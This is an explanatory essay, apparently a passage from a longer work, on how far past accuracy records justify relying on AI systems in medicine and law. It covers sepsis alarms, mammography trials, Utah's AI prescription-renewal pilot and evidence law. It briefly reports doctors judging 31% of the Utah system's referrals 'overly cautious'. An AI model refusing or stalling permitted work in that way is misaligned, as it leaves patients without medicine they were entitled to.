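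Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026), in *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, measured the effect on eight small open models. They combined four temperatures, from 0.5 to 2, with three levels of quantisation, which means storing a model's numbers less precisely to save memory. They then used each model at a temperature of 0.5 and the coarsest quantisation, after calibrating it under each of the twelve combinations. The target was again 90%, and these are the average coverages across models:

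| Test questions | Calibrated with the same settings | Other settings, average | Other settings, worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (hard exam questions) | 90.2% | 63.9% | 50.8% |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday reasoning) | 91.2% | 82.7% | 78.9% |
| DBpedia-14 (sorting encyclopedia entries) | 90.1% | 86.3% | 82.7% |

Every column used the same questions and trained models. On a fourth test, of actions on a phone, average coverage hardly changed. Some of these mismatches are larger than would be common in practice, as few deployers would calibrate at a temperature of 2 and then operate at 0.5. The averages also mix the two settings, so they do not show how much harm a change in quantisation alone would do.

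One remedy is to calibrate separately for each combination of settings and use the most cautious cut-off. This brought coverage back to 90% in nearly every case, but made the sets larger. It protects only against settings that someone thought to list, and a hospital that rents a model may not know which settings the provider uses.

### The sepsis alarm

Epic Systems supplies medical-record software to many American hospitals. Its sepsis model alerts staff when a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The first version was a fairly simple statistical formula that combined inputs such as laboratory results, medication and age.

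In 2021, Wong and colleagues published a test of Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of the stays, and the model raised an alarm in only 843 of these, missing two-thirds of the cases. It raised alarms in 6,971 stays overall, so about seven in eight were false. Its AUROC was 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported and the 0.5 expected from random scores. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, a later study of two emergency departments in Houston, cites the low detection rate as a reason to test such models in more hospitals.

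The gap has several possible causes, including different patients, different record-keeping and a different definition of sepsis, so it is not purely a case of distribution shift. A clearer case occurred at the same hospital in April 2020, when the pandemic changed its patients so much that false alarms multiplied and the hospital switched the model off (Finlayson et al., 2021).

Epic has since released a second version, now in use at hundreds of hospitals. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* covers 227,091 hospital stays in four health systems and reports AUROCs from 0.82 to 0.92. The 2021 result is therefore a poor guide to the current product. But performance varied widely between institutions, most alarms were still false, and the researchers advise each hospital to run its own test.

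The new version's record also depends on what counts as one case. The model updates a patient's score repeatedly during a stay. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports an AUROC of 0.86 when each stay counts once and 0.62 when each score counts separately. The share of alarms that were correct was 14.5% per stay but about 4% per score, or 24 false alarms for every true one. The per-score figures are more relevant to a nurse who has to respond to every alarm, though a hospital executive might reasonably quote the per-stay ones.

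### How use changes the cases

A successful system's record can go out of date because users learn from its answers. Suppose pharmacists ask 1,000 questions a month, 900 of them routine. After a year they have learned the common answers and stop asking 750 of the routine questions. Unusual questions now make up 100 of the remaining 250, or 40%, as they did with the children's ward, and accuracy has fallen to 91%. Nobody is worse off, because the system gives about 23 wrong answers a month instead of 30 and the pharmacists no longer need it for the easy questions.

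Other feedback is more harmful. If a sepsis alarm leads doctors to give antibiotics early, some patients never develop sepsis, and their alarms are recorded as false. If a developer retrains the model on those records, the model may learn that the warning signs are harmless and stay silent for patients who need treatment.

People also adapt to a system to defeat it. Once fraudsters learn which insurance claims a model approves, they submit more claims like those. Spelda and Stritecky single out such settings in *Human Induction in Machine Learning* because an adversary looks for the cases on which the record is misleading. Past accuracy then becomes a worse guide the more people depend on it.

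### Warning signs before the answers are known

A system may stay confident when the questions become unfamiliar, even if many of its answers are wrong. Saeed, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *SHIFT-JEV*, using language models that choose from a fixed list of options. The smaller of their two main models, Qwen3-0.6B, was right on 73.3% of familiar tasks but only 18.4% of banking requests, which it had to sort into 77 types. Even after further training, between 30% and 60% of its most confident answers on the hardest new tasks were wrong.

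Saeed and colleagues then set thresholds meant to keep the error rate among accepted answers at or below 10%. They tested these on nine kinds of changed case with three training runs each, giving 27 tests per model. A threshold on the model's top probability broke the limit in 15 tests for the smaller model and 5 for the larger one. A score that also used the margin between the top two options and the number of options broke it in 5 tests for the smaller model and 3 for the larger. Accepting only conformal sets with a single answer broke it in 14 tests for the smaller model, about as many as the simple threshold, and in 9 for the larger, more than either other method. The tests share many questions, so these counts allow only a rough comparison.

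They also looked for signals that could reveal a change without any right answers. Each trial had 200 familiar cases followed by 200 changed ones. The table shows how often each signal raised an alarm, for the smaller and then the larger model:

| Signal | New subject matter | New frequency of outcomes | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top probability | 98%, 97% | 0%, 0% | 2%, 5% |
| Distance from past questions | 97%, 98% | 0%, 0% | 6%, 5% |
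| How often the model gives each answer | 97%, 94% | 95%, 99% | 6%, 10% |

New subject matter was easy to spot, often within about a dozen cases. The first two signals missed changes in how often each outcome occurred, because each case still looked familiar. Counting the model's answers revealed these changes after about 36 cases. Counting takes almost no effort, so a hospital should at least track how often its system answers "safe".

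Tightening the threshold after an alarm may not fix the problem. When Saeed and colleagues switched to a stricter threshold after each alarm, the share of trials that broke the 10% limit on general exam questions fell from 98% to 44% for the smaller model, but only from 100% to 84% for the larger one. In one other set of trials, the stricter threshold made the accepted answers slightly worse.

Concept shift can go undetected by every signal of this kind. Suppose a common pair of drugs makes up 4% of the hospital's questions, and the system correctly calls it safe until a change in one drug's formula makes the combination dangerous. Pharmacists ask the same questions, and the system gives the same answers with the same confidence. Its accuracy has fallen from 97% to 93%, but everything a detector could measure has the same distribution as before. A detector with a 5% false-alarm rate will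 therefore still raise an alarm 5% of the time, the same rate as before the change. More data of the same kind won't help, so the hospital needs newly verified answers or outside information, such as a warning from the drug regulator.

### What an old record is worth after an update

When the provider replaces the model, a strict auditor would discard the record and start again. The 9,700 right answers came from a system that no longer exists, and Doula and Mühlhäuser's results show that even a change of settings can undo a guarantee. Spelda and Stritecky argue more generally that applying a test result to new conditions assumes that they are enough like the old ones. The usual evidence for this is that similar assumptions have held before, but relying on that evidence also assumes that new conditions will be like past ones, so the justification is circular.

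This argument can't settle the matter, because it applies equally to an unchanged model tomorrow, and nobody concludes that yesterday's audit was worthless. Spelda and Stritecky themselves look for a substitute in the work of the philosopher Gerhard Schurz, who weights competing prediction methods by their past success instead of proving that any one of them is reliable. With *m* methods and *n* rounds, the combined success rate trails that of the best method by at most 1.78√(ln *m*/*n*). A hospital could use this approach after each update to choose between assuming the old error rate and assuming nothing. But with two methods, the gap could be as large as 47 percentage points after ten updates and 5 points after a thousand, and the best method may itself be poor.

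The old record can still be useful after the model changes. Successive versions often share training data and methods, so a good predecessor is some reason to expect a good successor. Under the conservative Bayesian method, justified confidence in that expectation greatly reduces the number of new clean cases needed. A long history of successful updates could justify such confidence, but three or four would be too few.

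The audited questions are worth more than the score. The hospital can put all 10,000 to the new version, and where the answer has not changed, the old verdict still stands as long as the right answer has not changed either. Suppose only 200 answers differ. The new version corrects 90 errors, makes 60 new ones and replaces 50 wrong answers with other wrong answers. It therefore makes 270 errors instead of 300, and accuracy rises to 97.3%. The hospital also learns which 60 questions have become unsafe to rely on, which a new overall score would hide. If most of them concern infants, it may prefer the old version. (This comparison is worthless if the provider trained the new version on those questions.)

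Saeed and colleagues built a similar test into their system to screen updates they had trained themselves. The test accepted an update only if it did significantly better on 80 new cases and lost no more than 5 points on old ones. For the smaller model, the test accepted every useful update and rejected every one that could not help. For the larger model, it also rejected an update for financial news in all three runs, because gains of 2.5 to 7.5 points were too small to confirm with 80 cases. Other methods that accepted such updates ended up more accurate on that task.

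Setting the thresholds also required new evidence, and 160 cases per task were too few. After the smaller model's updates, 11.6% of its accepted answers on the original tasks were wrong, above the 10% limit. On financial news, only about five of its 400 answers met the new threshold, and two of those were wrong.

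## How medicine grants and limits reliance

Doctors have long had to rely on treatments without knowing whether they will help a particular patient. Regulators ask for trials on groups, approve a drug for a stated use and keep collecting reports of harm once it is on sale. London draws on this practice to argue that doctors can rely on an unexplained AI system as they rely on lithium. How far the practice applies to AI depends on what a drug trial establishes.

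### Testing a drug and testing software

A drug molecule works only at certain doses, on a certain schedule and in patients with a certain diagnosis, and other conditions or medicines can make it dangerous. Ratti and Zuchowski's *Can We Test AI Like We Test Drugs?* takes this point from London's work with Jonathan Kimmelman. On their account, drug developers gradually find the conditions under which a molecule does more good than harm, and the instructions for use matter as much as the molecule.

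Ratti and Zuchowski distinguish two kinds of reliability. A drug has "ensemble-reliability" if it works under the conditions the developers identified. It has "use-reliability" if a doctor can tell whether a new patient falls within those conditions. A trial in adults with healthy kidneys may establish ensemble-reliability, but the doctor still has to decide whether the result applies to an infant.

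They want AI developers to supply similar instructions, covering who should use the system, for what purpose, on what equipment and data, and how developers measured its performance. A program tested on scans processed by one manufacturer's software may fail on scans processed by another's. The intended user matters too, because if the screen is confusing, nobody can tell whether the program or its user made an error.

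Ratti and Zuchowski draw research methods from the comparison with drugs, but they don't take it as proof that the same trials will work. The comparison fails most clearly when AI systems change. A lithium tablet has the same active ingredient from one year to the next, but a provider can replace a model overnight, and some systems keep retraining on new data.

Software's performance also depends more on where it is used than a drug's does. Doctors can often name the features of a patient that alter a drug's effect, such as kidney function. A diagnostic program may also depend on the make of scanner or on how nurses fill in a form, and nobody can tell which of these to check without knowing how the program works. Ratti and Zuchowski give the example of a program that learns to recognise Covid-19 from symptoms such as loss of smell. As the virus mutates, those symptoms become less common and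 the program gets worse, but doctors can foresee this only if they know which symptoms the program uses.

### The Swedish mammography trial

The best example of a drug-style trial for AI is a breast-screening trial in Sweden. Ratti and Zuchowski cite its interim results from 2023, which covered about 80,000 women. Gommers and colleagues published the full results for about 106,000 women in *The Lancet* in January 2026 (*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening…*).

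Two radiologists normally read each mammogram in Sweden. The trial randomly assigned each woman either to this procedure or to one in which an AI program gave her scan a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The radiologists could see the score, and the program marked suspicious areas on the higher-scoring scans. People still made every decision about whom to call back.

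| | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Cancers diagnosed between screenings | 82 | 93 |
| Share found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

The second row matters because nobody can biopsy 100,000 apparently healthy women to find out which cancers the screening missed. The researchers instead followed the women and counted cancers found before the next screening was due. This gave them outcomes for women the screening had cleared, which a hospital's own records often lack.

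The AI-supported procedure did not raise more false alarms, and the interim results showed a 44% reduction in the radiologists' reading work.

An accuracy figure for the program alone could not have shown this, because it would have measured only how well the scores ranked the scans, not what radiologists would do with them. A radiologist may look harder at a scan scored 10, and less carefully at one scored 2 if they know that no colleague will read it. The trial compared the combined effect of the program, the rule for assigning readers and the readers' reactions with what the hospital would otherwise have done, which is the comparison a hospital needs when choosing between the two procedures.

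The rise from 73.8% to 80.5% still needs some care, because the percentage counts every cancer found at screening as a success, whether or not finding it helped the woman. The two groups were almost the same size and random assignment made them alike, so they should have contained about the same number of cancers. Screening with AI found 76 more of them, yet only 11 fewer appeared between screenings, a difference that could be due to chance. Most of the extra cancers therefore probably would not have appeared before the next screening. Some would have appeared later, when they were harder to treat. Others might never have caused harm, and finding those exposes women to treatment they did not need.

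The researchers designed the trial to test a more modest claim, that AI would not make cancers between screenings more than 20% more common. The results support that claim. They are good evidence that a hospital can drop most second readings without missing more cancers, and weaker evidence that women will live longer.

The trial used one AI program and one make of mammography machine, in one part of Sweden, with mostly experienced radiologists. It recruited women in 2021 and 2022, and the full results arrived about three years after the last woman joined, so a hospital that buys the program today will probably get a later version. Running stored scans through both versions would not show how radiologists respond to the later version's scores.

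### Learning when to hand a case to a clinician

The Swedish researchers chose their cut-off between 9 and 10 in advance. A system can instead use past cases to learn when a clinician would do better than the program. *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral to clinicians* (Dvijotham and colleagues, 2023) describes one such system, CoDoC.

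CoDoC needs three facts about each past case: the program's score, the clinician's opinion and the diagnosis that doctors later established. It does not need the scan or any access to the program's workings, so a hospital could use it with a commercial product. From these facts it estimates, for each range of scores, whether the program or the clinician was more often right. The pattern might look like this (the numbers are invented):

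| Program's score for cancer | Program right | Clinician right | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 99% | 97% | Program |
| 0.2 to 0.7 | 75% | 88% | Clinician |
| 0.7 to 1 | 93% | 90% | Program |

Unlike a simple confidence threshold, CoDoC takes the clinicians' errors into account. If the clinicians were right on only 70% of the cases in the middle row, CoDoC would leave those cases to the program.

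On past mammograms from the UK, CoDoC produced 25% fewer false alarms than the usual reading by two radiologists, missed no more cancers and cut the clinicians' work by about two-thirds. But this was a simulation, using opinions radiologists gave when they were reading every scan. Radiologists who receive only the hard cases may read them differently. The comparison would also go out of date, because once the program decides the easy cases, nobody records what a clinician would have said about them. To keep it current, a hospital would have to keep sending clinicians a random sample of those cases.

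A later German study, *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann et al., 2025), tested a related idea in ordinary practice with about 460,000 women at 12 sites. The program labelled scans it rated clearly normal and raised an alert when a radiologist passed a scan it rated highly suspicious. It gave no assessment of the remaining scans. Screening with the program found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it, and called back slightly fewer women.

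Radiologists in the German study could choose when to use the program, so the two groups may have differed in ways the researchers could not fully correct for. That makes the result weaker evidence than a randomised trial, though it covers far more women and more varied clinics. In both countries people still read every scan, so neither study shows what would happen if the program cleared women by itself.

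### Prescription renewals in Utah

Utah has gone further and plans to eventually let an AI system act before any doctor looks at the case. A company called Doctronic runs the system, which renews existing prescriptions for 30, 60 or 90 days. It cannot start a new drug or change a dose.

A patient proves who they are, photographs the pill bottle and answers questions about side effects, other medicines and recent illnesses. The system checks the prescription against a national pharmacy database. It then either renews the prescription or passes the case to a doctor. Utah's law would not normally allow this, so the state agreed to suspend enforcement for a year. Under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025, doctors check less as the record grows:

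1. For the first 250 patients, a doctor reviews every renewal before it goes to a pharmacy.
2. For the next 1,000 patients, a doctor reviews every renewal afterwards.
3. From then on, doctors review 5% to 10% of renewals each month.

Published accounts differ on whether the threshold of 250 applies to the whole programme or to each type of drug, and each is correct for a different period. The signed agreement set a single threshold of 250 patients, which the state later changed. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of medicines now moves on separately, after 250 prescriptions within that group and only with the state's approval.

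The new rule uses a better reference class, since success with allergy tablets is poor evidence of success with blood thinners. But drugs within a group can still differ greatly. The agreement's drug list has a class for inflammation and pain that includes both acetaminophen and prednisone, a steroid that can be dangerous to stop suddenly. If the state's groups follow those classes, 250 easy renewals could qualify the system to handle a few hard ones.

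The change from counting patients to counting prescriptions also weakens the evidence a little. Doctronic co-founder Matt Pavelle says in Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* that many people return almost immediately for a second or third renewal. Renewals for the same patient are not independent cases, so 250 prescriptions from 100 patients are weaker evidence than 250 prescriptions from 250 patients.

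The evidence before launch came from urgent care, not prescription renewals. Doctronic's proposal cited a study of 500 urgent-care consultations, in which the system's leading diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81% of cases and its treatment plan matched in 99.2%. Two of the study's authors founded the company. Diagnosing a sore throat is not much like deciding whether a patient should stay on a blood-pressure drug, so the early reviews had to supply nearly all the evidence about renewals.

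### What 97% agreement means

In May 2026, the state published results for the first five months. The system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the first doctor to review those recommendations agreed with 91% of them. A second doctor reviewed the cases the first did not approve. At least one of the two doctors approved 97% of the recommended renewals.

Doctronic's own doctors produced these figures. Stanford Law School's *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) noted in March that nobody had planned an independent evaluation. The state has since started one, using ten volunteer clinicians, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026).

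The 97% also comes from a one-sided procedure. A second doctor reviewed only the cases in which the first had objected, so the second review could raise the figure but not lower it. If two doctors had reviewed every renewal, the share that both approved could not have exceeded 91%.

The second doctors sided with the system in about two-thirds of the disputed cases. Normal disagreement between reviewers, the explanation given in Fierce Healthcare's report, accounts for only part of this result. If the first doctors' objections had been unrelated to the patient, a second doctor would have repeated them about 9% of the time, and both would have objected to about 0.8% of renewals. Both objected to 3%, so some of these renewals must have had something about them that worried doctors.

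The choice between the two figures could decide whether a system advances. For its newer pilots, in which AI diagnoses and treats conditions such as mild acne, Utah requires at least 95% agreement with doctors before lighter review begins. Doctronic's agreement with the state lists the same measure as a benchmark but gives no number. If the state applied the 95% standard, Doctronic would fail when judged by the first doctor's verdict but pass on the company's preferred measure.

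When the system declined a renewal and passed the case to a doctor for clinical reasons, the doctors agreed in 69% of cases and called the decision "overly cautious" in the other 31%. Doctronic's other co-founder, Adam Oskowitz, said that the company could "tune the system" to approve more. That would save some patients a wait, but the agreement figures come from the system before the change. The extra renewals would be ones it had previously rated too doubtful to approve, and doctors would probably object to more of those than to the average renewal.

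Later figures, which the Utah public radio station KUER published in October 2026 and Nonalgorithmic summarises, show that the record is still small. Patients made 2,317 requests from January to September, and the AI completed fewer than 600 of them. In 13 of the renewals that doctors reviewed, both reviewers disagreed with the AI and flagged a safety concern. If the AI completed all 13, they make up more than 2% of its completed requests.

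Doctronic also reports no adverse events. But in the pilot's first phase, doctors can stop a bad renewal before it reaches a pharmacy, so this is a record of the AI and the doctors together. In the second phase, a patient might already have the tablets by the time two doctors agreed the renewal was unsafe. The pilot was still in its first phase seven months after it began. Its original term ended in October 2026, and continuing it requires a new decision by the state.

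At this pace, the later checks would find very little. Fewer than 600 completed renewals in nine months is fewer than 67 a month, so reviewing 5% to 10% would mean reading three to seven cases a month. If 3% of renewals were unsafe, a sample of seven would include none of them about four times in five. The sample would grow with the number of patients, but a fixed minimum number of reviews would be safer than a percentage.

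The drug classes raise the opposite problem. The agreement lists at least nine, and if each needed 250 reviewed prescriptions, the total would be 2,250. That is nearly three years' worth at the present rate, and the rarely used classes would take longer. The state will be under some pressure to accept fewer than 250 per class.

### What the reviewers could not see

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state in April to suspend the pilot at once. Its members had learned of the agreement only after the system was running. They argued that each renewal is a chance to adjust the dose, look for side effects and check whether the drug still works, and that patients who skip this review may stay on the wrong treatment for months or years.

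The state refused the next day. Officials replied in the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that a doctor was reviewing every renewal, that several medical professionals had examined the plan before launch, and that the state could cancel the pilot at any time. They invited the board to study the data with them, and the two sides later set up a joint working group. The American College of Physicians (2026) wrote to the board in June with its own concerns and asked it to press for strong safeguards.

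The reply answers the fear that the system was already renewing prescriptions unsupervised, and answers it well, but it does not address the board's point about what a renewal is for. The doctors who judged the system's recommendations used the information it had gathered. If a patient's kidneys have been failing since the last blood test, and neither the patient nor the pharmacy database reports it, the system and the reviewing doctor will agree on the same mistake.

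The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy recognised the gap. Its *Policy Memorandum* (2026) lists information that a full medical record can contain but a pharmacy record lacks, including laboratory results, blood-pressure readings and notes from recent hospital stays. It concedes that this information matters most for long-term illness, which is what the pilot treats. Researchers writing in JAMA Internal Medicine, quoted by Nonalgorithmic, say that "rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see."

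In the state's defence, ordinary renewals often fall short of the board's description. According to the memorandum, doctors covering for colleagues approve queued renewals with little review, and most states let pharmacists give emergency refills based on dispensing records alone. About 22% of adults in Utah have no regular primary care provider, and without the AI they may get no medicine.

This argument about the comparison is fair, and a trial like the Swedish one could settle it. Researchers could randomly offer some patients the AI service and keep others on the usual route, then compare hospital admissions and missed doses. Utah's pilot has no such comparison group, so even a perfect agreement rate would not show whether patients are better off. In an early status report, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy acknowledged that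 the state did not yet have robust evidence of benefit and had left most of those measurements for later phases.

The memorandum recommended asking, but not requiring, patients to share their medical records or speak to a doctor. The stated reason was that the agreement's drug list already excluded medicines that need routine laboratory monitoring. But the memorandum also names metformin and statins among the drugs for which blood tests are relevant, and both are on that list.

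For riskier drugs, the memorandum proposed stricter conditions. Before renewing a blood thinner such as apixaban, the system would have to ask about signs of bleeding, new painkillers and planned operations, and refer the case to a doctor if the patient answered yes to any question. The first renewal would last only 30 days, and the patient would have to see a doctor at around 90 days. The state has since removed flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug, from the list. These measures improve safety more than a higher agreement rate would, because they supply missing information or keep the AI away from cases where that information matters most.

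### What American regulators require

Utah can suspend its own rules but not federal ones. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates drugs and medical devices, has signalled that it does not plan to intervene, according to Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that Doctronic's executives would not tell reporters whether they had asked for the FDA's permission.

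When the FDA does regulate medical software, it reviews the product for a stated use, as it does with a drug. But most AI devices reach the market after their makers show they are substantially equivalent to a device already on sale, which often requires no new patient trial. A hospital should therefore not assume that a program with FDA clearance has evidence like that from Sweden.

Since 2016, federal law has exempted from device regulation some programs that advise health professionals, provided the professional can independently review the basis for the advice. Programs that analyse medical images do not qualify. The exemption makes sense if the professional does the review. If the professional skips it because the program's reasoning is hard to follow or time is short, patients depend on a track record that no regulator has examined.

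The FDA handles software that changes through a predetermined change control plan. A manufacturer describes in advance which changes it intends to make, how it will test each one and what could go wrong. If the FDA approves the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again. For example, the maker of a mammography program might plan to retrain it on images from a new scanner, and commit to releasing the update only if it finds at least as many cancers as the current version in a fixed set of test scans and raises no more false alarms.

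This is a sensible way to address the weakest part of the drug comparison, because it approves a procedure for changing the product along with the product itself. It works less well if the manufacturer keeps using the same test scans to choose updates, since the results will then overstate accuracy. It also assumes the manufacturer controls the changes. A company that builds a device on a language model rented from another firm may not know when that firm alters the model, and so may be unable to plan for the changes.

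The idea of a stated use also fits generative AI poorly. In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper that considers generative AI devices on two axes, how independently the device acts and how serious an error would be. The paper creates no obligations, but its axes help describe what Utah has done. As Doctronic moves from review of renewals before they are sent to review of occasional samples, the system acts more independently, while the harm from a wrong renewal stays the same. That harm also varies widely within a single drug list, from a mild antihistamine to a blood thinner. A regulator that followed both axes would require much less evidence to move the antihistamine to the sampling phase than to move the blood thinner.

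Once a device is on the market, its manufacturer must tell the FDA about deaths and serious injuries that the device may have caused. These reports can reveal a new kind of failure, but they can't be used to calculate an error rate without figures on how often the device is used. They also miss errors that nobody connects with the software. For example, a woman whose cancer appears a year after a clear mammogram may never learn what score the program gave her scan.

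Utah goes further by requiring Doctronic to report each month how many renewals its system accepted and refused, and how often doctors agreed with the decisions they reviewed. In the state's newer pilots for diagnosis and treatment, a company must report a severe adverse event within 24 hours, and the report immediately returns its system to full review by doctors.

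## How the law treats records of reliability

Utah decided how much evidence it wanted before patients relied on Doctronic. Courts usually consider an AI answer later, when someone offers it as proof or a lawyer has relied on it and it turns out to be false. They have no single rule for track records. Police may search a car because a drug dog did well in training, and litigants may let a program decide which of a million documents to hand over. But courts will rarely hold someone liable on a percentage alone, and no success rate excuses a lawyer who cites a nonexistent case.

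### The gatecrasher paradox

The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen set out the best-known puzzle about statistical proof in *The Probable and the Provable* (1977). A thousand people watch a rodeo, but only 499 paid. The organisers sue one spectator, picked at random, for the price of admission. In a civil case they have to show only that their claim is more likely than not, and the chance that this spectator did not pay is 50.1%, so they should win. By the same argument they should win against all thousand spectators and collect a second payment from the 499 who already paid.

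In the version with Alfred, 990 of the 1,000 spectators got in free, so the chance that he did is 99%, and most people still think a court should not hold him liable on that figure alone. Yet courts decide cases on the word of a single eyewitness, who may well be right less than 99% of the time. A court that only wanted to make few mistakes would hold all 1,000 spectators liable and be wrong about ten of them.

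Philosophers have offered three main explanations of what the eyewitness provides and the ticket count does not.

In *Liability and Individualized Evidence* (1986), Judith Jarvis Thomson looked for a causal connection between the evidence and the conduct it is meant to prove. A witness who saw Alfred climb the fence says so because Alfred climbed it, but Alfred's conduct had almost no effect on the ticket count.

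David Enoch, Levi Spectre and Talia Fisher, in *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge* (2012), asked what would have happened if Alfred had paid. The witness probably would not have accused him, but the count would have been nearly the same. They call evidence like the witness's testimony sensitive. They think courts should value sensitivity because of its effect on incentives, not for its own sake. If the organisers can win against anyone once enough people have climbed the fence, Alfred will lose whether or not he buys a ticket, so he has little reason to buy one.

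Martin Smith's *When Does Evidence Suffice for Conviction?* (2018) asks whether an error would need an explanation. If the witness is wrong, there must be some reason, such as bad light, a lie or a lookalike. If Alfred turns out to be one of the ten who paid, no explanation is needed, because ten people did pay. Smith says the witness's evidence gives "normic" support, meaning that it would be abnormal for the claim to be false given that evidence.

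### A suspect named by software

Suppose two AI systems each name Alfred as a burglar. One uses his age, address and past arrests to estimate how likely he is to commit burglary. The other compares his photograph with a face on a security camera.

The first system does as badly as the ticket count on all three tests. It would have named Alfred even if he had spent the night in hospital, because nothing that happened at the house affects its output. Its output is a statistic about people like Alfred, however accurate the system is.

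The camera system does much better because the burglar's face helped cause the match. If somebody else had broken in, the camera would have recorded a different face and the program would probably not have picked Alfred, so a match is evidence about him in particular. The program's error rate is still a statistic, but it describes the program, much as an eye test describes a witness. A court can use that rate to decide how far to trust the match.

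Individualised evidence can still be weak. If the program wrongly matches one innocent face in 10,000 and the police search 500,000 photographs, they should expect about 50 false matches and at most one correct match. With no other evidence, the chance that Alfred is the burglar is at most about 2%. The philosophers' tests help to explain why a high probability may not be enough, but a court also needs to know the probability. After police in Detroit wrongly arrested Robert Williams because of a face-recognition match, the city agreed in 2024 that its officers would not arrest anyone on such a match alone.

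A language model is harder to classify. Suppose a detective gives a chatbot the case file and it names Alfred. Its answer depends on the evidence in the file, which supplies a causal link of sorts. But if the answer is wrong, there may be no particular fault that explains the error, because such models sometimes invent things even when they are working normally. On Smith's account, that would make the answer more like the ticket count. Eyewitnesses also make mistakes routinely, though, so the contrast may be less sharp. In this case, the court could more simply read the file itself.

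Courts sometimes accept a bare statistic. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), women harmed by a drug their mothers had taken decades earlier could not tell which company had made the pills. California's highest court let them recover damages from each manufacturer in proportion to its market share. This ruling is easier to defend than one against the whole rodeo crowd, because over many claims each company pays for roughly the harm it did.

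### Error rates and the facts of the case

Before an American jury hears expert evidence, the judge must decide whether to let it in. Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires the party offering it to show that four things are more likely than not:

1. The evidence will help the jury.
2. It rests on sufficient facts or data.
3. It comes from reliable principles and methods.
4. The expert applied those methods reliably to the facts of the case.

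In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the Supreme Court told judges to consider a method's known or potential error rate, along with factors such as whether anyone had tested it and whether other scientists accepted it. A track record is therefore directly relevant to the third condition, but a low error rate does not satisfy the fourth.

In 2016 the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology reviewed an FBI study in which fingerprint examiners made six false identifications in 3,628 comparisons of prints from different people. That is about one in 600, with a 95% upper confidence limit of one in 306. These figures are good evidence for the method, but they don't show that a particular examiner followed it when faced with a smudged print. The council wanted separate evidence of that. Ratti and Zuchowski similarly distinguish between a drug that works under stated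 conditions and a doctor who can tell whether a patient meets them.

In *Matter of Weber* (2024), a New York estate case, an expert used Microsoft's Copilot to check a damages calculation but could not remember what he had asked it. The judge asked Copilot an investment question on three court computers and got $949,070.97, $948,209.63 and a little over $951,000. These answers differ by only about 0.3%. The more serious problem was that nobody could reconstruct what the expert had done, so even an excellent track record for Copilot would not have supported his use of it.

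### A drug dog's training record

The Supreme Court has accepted a record of reliability with much less inquiry into the individual case when deciding only whether police could search. In 2006 a Florida officer stopped Clayton Harris for an expired number plate and walked a drug-detection dog called Aldo around his truck. Aldo signalled at the door handle. The officer searched the truck and found none of the drugs Aldo was trained to detect, but did find ingredients for making methamphetamine.

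In *Florida v. Harris* (2013), the US Supreme Court unanimously held that prosecutors do not always have to produce a drug-detection dog's field records to show that the dog is reliable. Florida's highest court had required those records, including how often the dog had signalled when there were no drugs. The Supreme Court said that good performance in a certification or training programme can be enough, provided the defendant has a chance to challenge that evidence. A defendant can argue, for example, that the training was too lax or that the officer prompted the dog.

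The Court's reason is good. If a dog misses drugs in a car, the police usually don't search it and never learn of the mistake. If the dog signals at an empty car, it may have smelled drugs that were there the day before. Trainers know where they have hidden the drugs, so they can count both misses and false alerts. Hospitals that biopsy only the patients their system flags have the same trouble finding the cases it missed.

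But a drug dog's training record is a poor guide to how often its alerts in the street will be right. Suppose a dog alerts to 95% of containers or cars with drugs and 5% of those without. If half the containers in training hold drugs, 95% of its alerts there will be correct. If one car in a hundred holds drugs, only 16% of its alerts to cars will be correct. Handlers can also affect how often alerts are right. In a 2011 experiment, Lisa Lit and colleagues had 18 handlers and their dogs search rooms that contained no drugs, after telling the handlers that paper markers showed where some were hidden. The teams reported 225 alerts, all false.

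*Harris* is easier to accept because only a search was at stake. Police need only "probable cause" for such a search, which is a lower standard than proof at trial, and they can check the dog's answer by opening the car. The decision would be a poor precedent for convicting somebody on an AI system's answer because the system had passed its tests.

### Proposed Rule 707

Rule 702 was written with human experts in mind. How it applies is less clear when a police officer who only pressed the button testifies that a program identified the defendant. In August 2025 the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, which drafts these rules for the federal courts, published a proposed Rule 707 for such cases. Under it, "machine-generated" evidence offered without an expert would have had to meet Rule 702's four conditions.

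The committee received 59 written comments by its deadline. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) includes minutes that record 3 in favour, 27 in favour with changes and 27 against.

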